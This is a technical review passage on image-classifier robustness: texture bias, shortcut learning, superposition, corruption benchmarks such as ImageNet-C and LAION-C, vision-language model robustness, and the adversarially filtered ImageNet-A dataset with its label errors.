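The best-known evidence that classifiers rely on superficial patterns in ordinary photographs comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019). Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues tested people and ImageNet-trained networks on pictures whose shape and texture disagree, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with about 22% of a ResNet-50's.

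To test whether the training images were responsible, they repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which kept the outlines but made texture useless for predicting the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose the shape about 81% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues note that removing texture from the training images also improved accuracy on some corruptions, though Hendrycks and colleagues found that it hardly helped on their unedited photographs.

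The preference for texture is not a fixed property of neural networks. In 2023 Dehghani and colleagues reported that ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, chose shape over texture in 87% of cases where the two conflicted, the highest figure for any model up to then. A network with a high score may still use texture, and the score does not measure reliance on fine patterns that are neither shape nor visible texture.

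In 2020 Geirhos and others grouped such findings under the name shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that works on the usual test images but fails when conditions change. For example, a network that recognises cows by the grass around them will fail to recognise a cow on a beach. The dragonfly that ResNet-50 labelled a banana is another example, if the yellow shovel caused the error.

Non-robust features are also shortcuts, but many shortcuts are robust in the ℓp sense. Changing each pixel value by at most eight intensity levels cannot turn a meadow into a beach or an elephant's skin into a cat's fur, so adversarial training does not particularly discourage a network from using the meadow as a cue.

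### Too many features for one layer

Gorton and Lewis propose that adversarial examples arise from superposition inside the network, which they also use to explain why adversarial training reduces accuracy. If each feature is a direction in a layer's space and there are more features than dimensions, the features cannot all be at right angles, so activating one slightly activates others. Training keeps this interference low on ordinary images, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can make it add up. Suppose 80 unrelated features each overlap with the "deer" feature by 0.2, and the attacker activates each of them by 0.05. Each contributes only 0.01 to the deer feature, but together they contribute 0.8. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same addition of many small changes, but in pixels rather than features.

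Gorton and Lewis tested this first on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x holds the 100 feature values, W and b are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Because the researchers choose the features, they can measure the overlap exactly. They can also control it by changing the density of the inputs, which is how often features are present. The network represents only about as many features as it has hidden units when every feature is present in every input, but it represents more when most are absent most of the time. Across 30 networks trained on inputs of different density, vulnerability to attack rose with the number of features represented per hidden unit, except for a dip where features had settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions.

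Conversely, adversarial training reduced the interference by about half. But the robust networks were often harder to attack than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

The indirect evidence for ResNet-18 comes from sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately, as expected if those networks had less superposition. In the network's last stage, unaltered images activated 126 dictionary features on average, compared with 351 for images attacked with PGD and 128 for images attacked with the single-step method. Single-step attacks often fool ordinary networks, so an attack can work without activating many more features in that stage.

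The reconstruction result also has a simpler explanation. A network that has learned to ignore faint patterns has fewer features to represent, so it should be easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct, whether or not overlap made the original network vulnerable. Nobody yet knows how to change only the amount of superposition in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot say how much of the vulnerability it causes, though they think it could be the main cause. The toy-network experiments support a causal role for superposition in those networks, but the ResNet-18 results are only compatible with one.

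The superposition and non-robust feature explanations can both be true. If the overlapping features are useful, a perturbation that activates many of them contains real information about the target class. A network would need that information to learn from perturbed images of cats labelled as deer.

### Fine detail and errors on unedited photographs

All of these experiments on non-robust features used altered images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues claimed in *Natural Jammers* (October 2026) that the same kind of feature also causes errors on ordinary photographs. If they are right, non-robust features directly link adversarial vulnerability to natural failures.

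They ran two ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary and one with adversarial training (ℓ2 budget 1.0), on the 50,000 unaltered validation images of ImageNet:

| Which network was right | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 33,071 | 66.14% |
| Only the ordinary one | 5,002 | 10.00% |
| Only the robust one | 2,140 | 4.28% |
| Neither | 9,787 | 19.57% |

Zhang and colleagues studied the 2,140 images that only the robust network classified correctly. They argue that fine patterns in these images, which they call natural jammers, mislead the ordinary network, and that the robust network succeeds because it is less sensitive to them. When they filtered out the high frequencies, meaning the finest detail, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of the images correctly. It also classified some correctly when they cropped the edges.

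They then added the fine detail of these images to the coarse structure of images that both networks had classified correctly. The ordinary network gave the combined picture the first image's wrong label in only 0.17% of pairs. They conclude that fine detail misleads the network only when it aligns precisely with the coarse structure of its own image, and they describe this as causal evidence.

The filter changed a wrong answer into a right one for about 680 images, but the way the images were selected makes some recovery almost certain. The ordinary network's accuracy on the 2,140 images is zero by definition, so any change to its answers can only raise the score. Selection has the opposite effect on the images that both networks got right, where the same filter lowered accuracy from 100% to 85.1%, a loss of about 4,900 correct answers.

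Many of the 2,140 images may lie close to the ordinary network's decision boundary, where almost any small change can change its answer. Other results in the paper fit this explanation. Cropping 2% of the image removed 738 of the 2,140 from the group and brought in 873 others. Zhang and colleagues take this turnover as a sign that the vulnerability moves around and never goes away, but images near the boundary would also enter and leave the group in this way. The ordinary network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 52%, compared with 66% on the images that only it got right. The group also depends heavily on which networks define it. When two such groups were defined using different architectures, the images they shared typically made up less than 15% of the two groups' combined images.

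Comparing two ordinary networks trained from different random starting weights would help to decide the matter, since they too would disagree on some photographs. If filtering restored about 32% of the images that only the second network had classified correctly, the recovery would have nothing to do with robustness. If it restored far fewer, the claim about non-robust features would be much stronger. Zhang and colleagues tried 17 robust networks but report no comparison between two ordinary ones.

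The grafting test cannot fill this gap. With 1,000 classes, a label picked at random would match 0.1% of the time, so a rate of 0.17% shows that the fine detail carried almost no information about the wrong label to its new image. Fine detail could work only in its original place, or it could have tipped a close decision without favouring that label in particular. The wrong label may also have come mainly from the coarse structure, as when a husky is mistaken for a malamute mostly because it looks like a sled dog. As a check, the researchers split images into coarse and fine parts and recombined them, which kept the wrong answer in 99.9% of cases. This result was bound to be close to 100%, because recombining the parts restores the original image apart from rounding.

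Even if fine patterns do cause these errors, adversarial training added more errors than it removed. The robust network correctly classified 2,140 photographs that the ordinary one got wrong, but it misclassified 5,002 that the ordinary one had classified correctly.

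## Corruption benchmarks: noise, blur, weather and compression applied by algorithm

When a network gets an ordinary photograph wrong, it is hard to tell why, because the photograph may combine an odd angle, a confusing background and misleading fine detail. Hendrycks and Dietterich avoided this problem by using a program to degrade ImageNet's validation images with one effect at a time. The objects, angles and labels stay the same, so any loss of accuracy comes from the effect.

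### ImageNet-C and its training rule

Their test set, ImageNet-C, has 15 corruptions in four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, which arises because light comes in discrete packets; and impulse noise, the stray coloured dots that bit errors can cause.
- Blur: the effect of a lens out of focus, of frosted glass, of a fast-moving camera, and of a camera rushing towards the object.
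- Weather: snow, frost on the lens, fog, and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic distortion (which stretches or squeezes small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruptions has five levels of severity, which makes 75 test conditions. Applying all of them to the 50,000 validation images gives 3.75 million corrupted images. Where possible, the program randomly varies the corruption, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image.

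Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions it has not seen in training. Earlier researchers had found that training a network on one type of blur was not enough to make it handle others, so a high score after training on the test corruptions would be little evidence that a network could handle new ones. In the first version of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), they told researchers not to train on any of the 75 test corruptions. In the 2019 version, they discourage it and ask researchers who do it to say so. They allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise, and supply four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation) for tuning a method before testing.

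### Mean corruption error

Fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hardest corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide each classifier's errors by AlexNet's. If E(f, c, s) is the error rate of classifier f on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s)

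The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. A relative version counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

Relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, c, s) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, c, s) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

Here is an example for fog, with invented numbers:

| Network | Unaltered images | Fog 1 | Fog 2 | Fog 3 | Fog 4 | Fog 5 | Sum for fog |
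|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 350 |
| New network | 20% | 30% | 42% | 55% | 68% | 80% | 275 |

The new network's corruption error is 275/350, or 79%. The relative version subtracts five times each network's error rate on unaltered images from its sum, which gives (275 − 100)/(350 − 200), or 117%. The new network makes fewer errors at every severity, but fog raises its error rate by an average of 35 percentage points, compared with 30 for AlexNet.

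### ImageNet-P and the flip rate

A companion test set, ImageNet-P, measures whether a classifier keeps its answer while an image changes very slightly. Each sequence has more than 30 frames and uses one of ten perturbations. In one type of sequence the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time. In others it rotates, tilts, brightens or fills with snow. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames to which the classifier gives different answers:

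FP = P(f(xⱼ) ≠ f(xⱼ₋₁))

The frames in a noise sequence do not develop from one another, so the benchmark compares each frame with the clean original. Dividing a model's flip probability by AlexNet's gives the flip rate, and averaging this rate over the ten perturbations gives the mean flip rate.

ResNet-18's prediction changed between 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames when the picture gradually changed size, or four or five times in a sequence of 31 frames. This flip rate doesn't depend on the correct label, so a network that gave the same wrong label in every frame would get a perfect score.

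### What changed from AlexNet to ResNet

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks that had trained only on clean ImageNet images.

| Network | Error, unaltered images | mCE | Relative mCE | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% | 66.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 103.9% | 72.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% | 58.0% |
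| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% | 56.4% |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4% | 84.6% | 46.9% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% | 43.2% |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell by almost a quarter but relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed". Their figures imply that AlexNet misclassified about 79% of the corrupted images and ResNet-50 about 61%. Corruption raised the error rate by about 35 percentage points for AlexNet and about 37 for ResNet-50, so ResNet-50 did better on corrupted images mainly because it was already more accurate on clean ones.

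That conclusion depends on measuring the loss in percentage points, which favours weak classifiers. AlexNet classified only 56.5% of unaltered images correctly, so it had less accuracy to lose. Robustness had improved when measured as the share of original accuracy kept on corrupted images, which was about 37% for AlexNet and about 51% for ResNet-50.

DenseNet and ResNeXt networks, which combine more internal features than ResNets do, improved on both versions of mCE. DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on unaltered images but had a lower mCE, so accuracy on clean images does not fully determine accuracy on corrupted ones.

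### Augmentation, size and adaptation

Cleaning up images before classifying them brought small gains at best. When Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned ResNet-50 on images with evened-out local contrast, its mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 76.7% to 74.5%. Denoising raised it to 82.1%, probably because it also removed fine detail from images that had no noise.

Augmentation, which varies the training images so that the network learns to ignore the variations, helped more. Adding the repainted ImageNet pictures from the texture experiments to the ordinary training images lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 69.3%. Networks tend to memorise a fixed set of distortions, so later methods tried to make the variations more diverse.

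*AugMix* (2019) applies several chains of simple random operations, such as rotation, to the same image and blends the results. The blend stays close to the original, whereas a single long chain would soon make the image unrecognisable. Training also penalises the network for assigning different class probabilities to different versions of the same image.

DeepAugment, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), distorts training images by passing them through a second network that would normally reproduce them, such as one built for image compression. Random changes to that network's internal values create distortions that are hard to program by hand but usually leave the object recognisable. The classifier then trains on the distorted and clean images together.

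Larger models are usually more robust too. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) compared 49 architectures under matched training settings and found this pattern in almost every family, except for some lightweight designs. The five best architectures on ImageNet-C were all convolutional networks, while the five best against AutoAttack were all transformers. Since the training was the same, architecture seems to affect the two kinds of robustness differently. But networks without adversarial training usually do very badly under AutoAttack, so the AutoAttack ranking may reflect only small differences.

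Test-time adaptation adjusts the network while it is in use. Many networks contain batch normalisation, which subtracts each internal feature's average over the training images and divides by its spread. Suppose a feature has an average of 10 and a spread of 2 in training, and fog lowers the average to 6. The normalised value for a typical foggy image is then −2 instead of 0. Recomputing the average from a batch of foggy test images brings this value back to 0 and requires no labels. Other methods also adjust some of the weights to make the network's predictions on the test images more confident.

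The standard ImageNet-C procedure tests a fixed network, so it understates the robustness of one that could adapt to the corruption. This matters more for a camera that films the same fog for an hour than for a single photograph or a stream that mixes many kinds of damage, where there is no common shift to measure. Adapting to ImageNet-C's own images is hard to reconcile with the rule against training on them, so adapted and fixed networks are best ranked separately.

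### Simulated and real damage

Another complaint about ImageNet-C is that its damage is simulated. To test whether this matters, *The Many Faces of Robustness* used 1,000 genuinely blurry photographs, which the researchers found by searching Flickr for the name of a class together with the word "blurry". *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) compares error rates on these photographs with error rates on ImageNet-C's four blurs:

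| Training | Simulated blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on the larger ImageNet-21K | 59% | 54.8% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |

The paper concludes that simulated corruptions track real ones, and the three models do rank in the same order on both. However, the sizes of the gains differ. Adding AugMix to DeepAugment reduced error by ten points on simulated blur but only 2.5 on real blur, and with 1,000 photographs each real figure has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. The comparison also covers no real fog, snow or noise. It supports using ImageNet-C to choose between methods more than to predict how much a method will help outdoors.

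Researchers may also invent augmentations that happen to resemble the test corruptions, which would defeat the purpose of the training rule without breaking it. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, which found that some augmentations worked well only because of this resemblance. The four extra corruptions offer little protection, since one of them, speckle noise, looks much like Gaussian noise. A better defence of DeepAugment is that it also beat other methods on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

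The problem also occurs beyond corruptions. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 74 papers that measured an additional property such as robustness or fairness. In 62 of them, the researchers also tried to improve that measure, but only 48 papers examined the effect on other measures.

### LAION-C: distortions that the web does not supply

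Li and colleagues' more basic objection to ImageNet-C is that a model may do well on it because the model has already trained on images with similar corruptions. Many vision models now learn from very large web datasets such as LAION, and searching LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions easily turns up noisy, blurred, snowy and compressed pictures.

They therefore designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web, each at five intensities, and applied them to 4,368 ImageNet images sorted into 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair. The table gives accuracy for four of the models they tested, compared with about 6% for random guessing.

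| Distortion | What it does | ResNet-50 | GPT-4o | ViT-H | EVA-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 28.0% | 42.8% | 45.2% | 48.8% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short, bent strokes | 18.8% | 45.4% | 51.2% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the colours | 20.8% | 65.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Makes alternate squares lighter and darker | 23.4% | 80.1% | 88.2% | 97.2% |
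| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with squares, circles and stars | 21.2% | 54.2% | 64.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | Scatters small patches of other pictures over it | 7.0% | 36.5% | 24.6% | 53.4% |
| Average | | 19.9% | 54.1% | 57.3% | 67.5% |

ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet. ViT-H is a large transformer that was first trained on about two billion LAION images and their captions. EVA-G, which performed best, was trained partly by filling in hidden parts of images, which Li and colleagues suggest may help it recognize covered objects. GPT-4o, a 2024 vision-language model that OpenAI has since replaced, was tested on a random subset of the images. When stickers caused it to make a mistake, its answer was usually something on the stickers.

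A test can be hard because its images are unfamiliar or because they no longer contain enough information. To separate these possibilities, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H on training images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, so the distorted images still contained much of the information. LAION-C was also farther from LAION than ImageNet-C was (about 70 versus about 40) on a standard measure of distance between image collections.

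The results weaken the case that modern models do well only because the test corruptions were in their training data. EVA-G was more than three times as accurate as ResNet-50 on distortions that neither model was probably trained on. More web data also does not guarantee a better score. A medium-sized transformer trained on LAION averaged 36.4%, while one of similar size trained on ImageNet-21K averaged 47.1%. Their accuracy on unaltered images was almost the same, though the second model also divided images into smaller patches.

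However, a model may score well without recognising the object. At the highest intensity, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think some models get the answer from what remains of the background.

### Vision-language models

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested eleven openly available vision-language models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, altering the images in 133 ways and leaving the questions unchanged. In the main comparison of nine models, removing the images lowered accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, but by only 11.9 points on the exam-style MMMU-Pro. A model can often guess the answer to an exam question from the text, so MMBench is the better test of vision.

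Depending on the model, between 64% and 91% of the mild corruptions there lowered scores by at most one point. But mild glass blur lowered them by 8.1 points on average, compared with 1.6 for a severe loss of brightness. Severe resampling and elastic distortion lowered scores the most, by up to 34 points. Saxena and colleagues suspect that these effects scramble the small patches into which the models divide an image, but they did not test this explanation.

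They also conclude that how severe a corruption looks is a poor guide to how difficult it is. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they chose the severity settings themselves, and "mild" blur need not match "mild" dimming. With glass blur, the mildest setting did more harm than the strongest, so the settings may not be in the intended order. Turning pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points and inverting their colours by 10.1, but either change can alter the correct answer to a question about position or colour.

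Model size had mixed effects. Saxena and colleagues calculated mCE using Gemma 3 as the baseline instead of AlexNet. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 77.5% and the 30-billion one 62.9%, but both lost more than a tenth of their accuracy in 3.8% of settings. As with ResNet-50, part of the larger model's advantage came from making fewer errors before the images were corrupted.

Researchers disagree about which corruptions matter most. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes vision-language models as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because the models' training data contain such corruptions, which fits Li and colleagues' argument about the web. But *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions* (Velayuthan and Tavakkoli, 2025) found that JPEG compression sharply reduced performance, whereas Saxena and colleagues' models were mostly robust to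 it. Velayuthan and Tavakkoli's tests included captioning, and compression may remove details that a caption needs but a multiple-choice question does not.

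## Photographs selected because a classifier fails on them: ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O

ImageNet-C contains the same kinds of corruption for every picture, whether or not they make a classifier fail. For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues kept only unaltered photographs that a classifier got wrong. They suspected that ordinary test images are too easy, because most are clear close-ups and a classifier can often use a shortcut to classify them correctly. Discarding every photograph that the classifier gets right also removes those it gets right by using a shortcut.

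### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

They started with 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen so that any confusion between them would be a serious mistake. Taking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier is a small error, but taking a Persian cat for a candle is not. They also left out classes that overlap, such as "honeycomb" and "bee house". For each class they then did the following:

1. Download photographs that users of iNaturalist or Flickr had labelled or tagged with the class, and others from the search engine DuckDuckGo.
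2. Run two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each photograph. They had fine-tuned one network on the 200 classes. The other had learned all 1,000 classes but could answer only with one of the 200.
3. Delete the photograph if either network classifies any crop correctly, or gives the correct class a probability above 15%.
4. Shorten the list so that no single confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, appears more than 15 times.
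5. Pick out by hand clear photographs that show only one of the classes.

The dragonfly class began with 81,413 photographs downloaded from iNaturalist. Filtering by the two networks' errors left 8,925, and the limit on repeated confusions cut these to 1,452. Graduate students who had memorised the list of classes picked 80 of the remaining photographs by hand and could have picked hundreds more. The finished dataset has 7,500 images across all classes.

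Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the students could classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. Someone who had not memorised the classes would probably do worse.

Only about one in a thousand of the dragonfly photographs ended up in the dataset, but about 11% passed the first stage of filtering, so the networks failed on every crop of at least that many. Some of these photographs were probably mislabelled or unrecognisable, since nobody had checked them yet, but ordinary photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies are clearly not rare.

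The selected images also differ from ImageNet's as a group. On a standard measure of the distance between image collections, ImageNet's validation and test sets are about 1 apart, while ImageNet-A is about 50 from either.

### What seemed to mislead the networks

After looking through tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that many errors came from the background. Networks learn to associate a whole image with its label, so anything that often appears near an object can become a cue for it. A hummingbird feeder led to the prediction "hummingbird", snow to "shovel", a dumpster to "garbage truck" and leafy branches to "capuchin".

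Other errors seemed to come from colour and texture. The network labelled one photograph "banana" with high confidence, but classified it correctly after the researchers changed its colours. This is better evidence than a guess about which part of a picture misled the network, although it comes from only one picture.

Networks also overgeneralized some categories. They classified bicycles and even plain circles as tricycles, keyboards and calculators as digital clocks, and thin radiating lines as a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders. Hendrycks and colleagues did not count how often each type of error occurred, so their list does not show which cause matters most.

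### Are they adversarial examples?

Hendrycks and colleagues quote a definition by Goodfellow and others of an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. The dragonfly pictures only partly fit this definition. The photographers weren't trying to fool a model, and nobody computed a perturbation, but the researchers searched 81,413 pictures for ones that a particular type of network got badly wrong.

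In his thesis *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, Steven Basart, one of the dataset's creators, compares the images to the work of a hypothetical "adversarial photographer" who can choose any camera viewpoint but has to submit a real photograph. The comparison makes sense for security because such an attacker doesn't need gradients and doesn't have to keep pixel changes within a limit.

ImageNet-A differs from adversarial examples in two ways. An adversary would search for new photographs to fool each new model, but ImageNet-A is fixed, so a model that does well on it might do much worse on photographs selected to fool that model. Its images also have no correctly classified originals from which to measure a distance, so an error on ImageNet-A is not evidence that a tiny perturbation could cause one. "Adversarially filtered", a term the thesis also uses, describes the images more accurately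 than "natural adversarial".

### The original results

Ordinary classifiers usually label at least 90% of ImageNet's own images of the 200 classes correctly. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%, where random guessing would score 0.5%. Two other architectures not used in the filtering, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, scored 2.11% and 2.16%. Images that fool one network of that generation therefore tend to fool others. Hendrycks and colleagues had reason to doubt this, because sentences filtered against one language model do not reliably fool others, even weaker ones.

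They then tried to raise the score with different training methods, more data and different architectures:

| Network | What was different | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary training | 2.17% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial training | 1.68% |
| ResNet-50 | Training images repainted in the style of artworks | 2.30% |
| ResNet-50 | AugMix | 3.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels | 6.6% |
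| ResNet-50 | CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Earlier training on photographs of places | 1.56% |
| ResNet-50 | Earlier training on ImageNet-21K, about 14 million images | 11.41% |
| ResNet-152 | More layers | 6.05% |
| Res2Net-152 | More layers and redesigned building blocks | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | A vision transformer with strong augmentation | 28.2% |

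The difference between ordinary and adversarial training is about 37 images out of 7,500. Adversarial training brought no benefit, but the gap is too small to show that it does harm, because two training runs of the same method can also differ. AugMix and the repainted images clearly reduce errors on simulated corruptions but helped little here.

Hendrycks and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A, or six thousand images, but it still scored below 2% on the rest. The training images were apparently too few or too varied for the network to learn to avoid these failures.

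"Natural Adversarial Examples" concluded that better architectures were the most promising route to robustness. The evidence is mixed. DeiT-base did best, but its developers had trained it with Mixup and other augmentations, and Mixup alone added more than four points to ResNet-50's score. The Res2Net result is clearer evidence, because making a ResNet deeper gave a much smaller gain.

### The "knee" at ResNet-50's accuracy

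In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues compared 204 models and, as part of this, plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ordinary images of the same classes. The points form a bent line, which they call a "knee". Models that are less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images corresponds to at least eight on ImageNet-A.

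A simple example shows how filtering can produce this shape. Suppose 100 images run from easiest to hardest, and every model gets all of them right up to some point and none beyond it. ResNet-50 gets 92 right, so the filter keeps the other 8. On those 8, a model that gets 90 of the original 100 right scores zero, one that gets 94 right scores 25%, and one that gets 96 right scores 50%. Above 92, each extra image a model gets right adds 12.5 percentage points to its score on the filtered set, even though no model has any special robustness. Real models differ more in which images they get wrong, and ImageNet-A's photographs come from different sources than ImageNet's test images, but the mechanism is the same.

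Taori and colleagues conclude that adversarial filtering does not necessarily produce a harder distribution shift. Accuracy initially drops less on test sets that researchers collected without using a model to select the images than on adversarially filtered ones, but later models recover the lost accuracy more slowly.

ResNet-50 sits at the knee of the line, and adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, which moves a network onto the flat part. We would expect the original score of 1.68% there even if adversarial training made a network somewhat better at unusual photographs than other networks with the same ordinary accuracy. ImageNet-A can therefore hardly detect such a benefit in a ResNet-50.

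A stronger network gives a different result. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that EfficientNet-B7 scored 38.09% on ImageNet-A with ordinary training and 44.70% with AdvProp, a form of adversarial training on both original and slightly perturbed images. But EfficientNet-B7 is on the steep part of the line, where a gain of less than one point on ordinary images could account for the whole improvement. Neither result is good evidence about whether protection against crafted perturbations also reduces natural failures.

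### Clutter and small objects

Li and colleagues compared these photographs with ImageNet's to find out why networks fail on them. They noticed that the object often takes up less of the picture, has more things around it, and appears in an unusual setting. For example, ImageNet's stingrays are mostly in water, while some of ImageNet-A's are on the shore or in the air.

The researchers first used a method that highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's answer. A ResNeXt-50 misclassified 94 of 100 random photographs from ImageNet-A, and in about 70% of those 94, the highlighted area did not overlap with the object. This highlighting is only a rough guide to what a network uses, so the researchers then changed the images given to the networks.

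One experiment turned classifiers into object detectors, which look for separate objects and label each one, and took the most confident label as the answer for the whole picture. A ResNeXt-101 classifier had an accuracy of 5.85% on ImageNet-A, or 7.43% with larger input images, while a detector built on the same network reached 22.31%. The best detector, built on EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp, reached 53.95%.

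In another, ten volunteers drew a box around the object in each photograph, and the classifiers received only the contents of the box, enlarged to the usual input size:

| Network | Whole photograph | Object only |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 25.17% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85% | 34.80% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | 49.29% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.73% | 59.63% |

Cropping removes the background and enlarges the object. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on the cropped objects at roughly their original size, and it scored 16.94%. They attribute the rise from 0% to 16.94% mostly to removing the background, and the further rise to 25.17% to enlarging the object.

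ResNet-50 is a poor choice for this calculation because the filter kept only images that it misclassified. Its score started at zero, so any change to the images could only raise it. The same problem affects the photographs that Zhang and colleagues selected for their experiments on fine detail. Cropping also raised the scores of the other networks, which were not used in the filtering, by 11 to 29 points. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect, though the split between background and size is less certain.

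Even after cropping, the best network still misclassified about 40% of the objects. To study the remaining errors, the researchers built ImageNet-A-Plus from 3,286 of the photographs. They trimmed the background until the object filled about as much of the picture as it does in ImageNet, and removed images that ResNet-50 could now classify. EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp scored 49.57% on this set. Two people who had practised on the classes scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600, so networks also have trouble with the objects themselves, for instance when they are partly hidden or seen from an odd angle.

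### Wrong labels

A filter that collects a classifier's failures may also collect labelling mistakes, because a correct answer counts as a failure when the label is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this by applying such filters to ImageNet's validation images, which other researchers had already relabelled. Of the 10,000 images in ImageNet-A's classes, 6.5% had a wrong label. A ResNet-50 filter much like ImageNet-A's original filter kept 2.3% of the images, and 24.1% of those had a wrong label.

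ImageNet-A's creators then checked their images by hand, which seems to have removed most of these mistakes. Guo had one annotator label 200 photographs from the published dataset without seeing any model's answers. The annotator could decide on 140 of them, and 10% of those had a wrong label (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%). That is no higher than the 11.1% error rate for ImageNet's validation images. The estimate is uncertain because of the 60 undecided photographs. The error rate for all 200 would be 7% if those 60 were all labeled correctly and 37% if they were all labeled wrongly.

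Li and colleagues removed only 127 of the 7,500 images from their cropped set, either because the images showed several classes of object or because volunteers could not find the labelled object. One photograph labelled "pretzel" contained no pretzel, and another labelled "cucumber" showed eyeshades that looked like cucumber slices. But the volunteers' main task was to draw boxes, so they may have overlooked some wrong labels.

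*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates that label errors are 1.7 to 5.8 times as common in test sets derived from ImageNet as in ImageNet itself. The estimate uses images on which two recent models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, agree, and it assumes that the models behave the same way on all the sets. That assumption is doubtful for photographs selected because they mislead a classifier, since two models can agree on a wrong answer.

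If Guo's figure of 10% is about right, a perfect classifier would score about 90% on the original labels, roughly the accuracy Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for people.

### Later scores and training data

By 2020 a much larger network was close to that level. Li and colleagues cite a score of 83.7% for EfficientNet-L2, which Google researchers had trained with a large amount of data from outside ImageNet. Developers have since trained many models on billions of web images, so 83.7% may no longer be the record. Still, a larger network trained on more data correctly classified most of the photographs that nearly every network had gotten wrong a year earlier, as the steep part of the knee would suggest.

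A model may score high on ImageNet-A because it has already seen the test images. The photographs came from public websites, and Li and colleagues warn that training data collected from the internet may come from the same sources. This is hard to check for EfficientNet-L2. Li and colleagues say its extra training data was 3.5 billion Instagram images, but Taori and colleagues, who tested the network, say it was a private Google collection of 300 million images.

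Researchers can inspect LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) compares each ImageNet-A photograph with its closest match in LAION-400M and in ImageNet's training set. The matches were about equally close in both, so LAION-400M does not appear to contain an unusual number of near-copies of ImageNet-A photographs. This comparison of whole collections could still miss a small number of exact duplicates.

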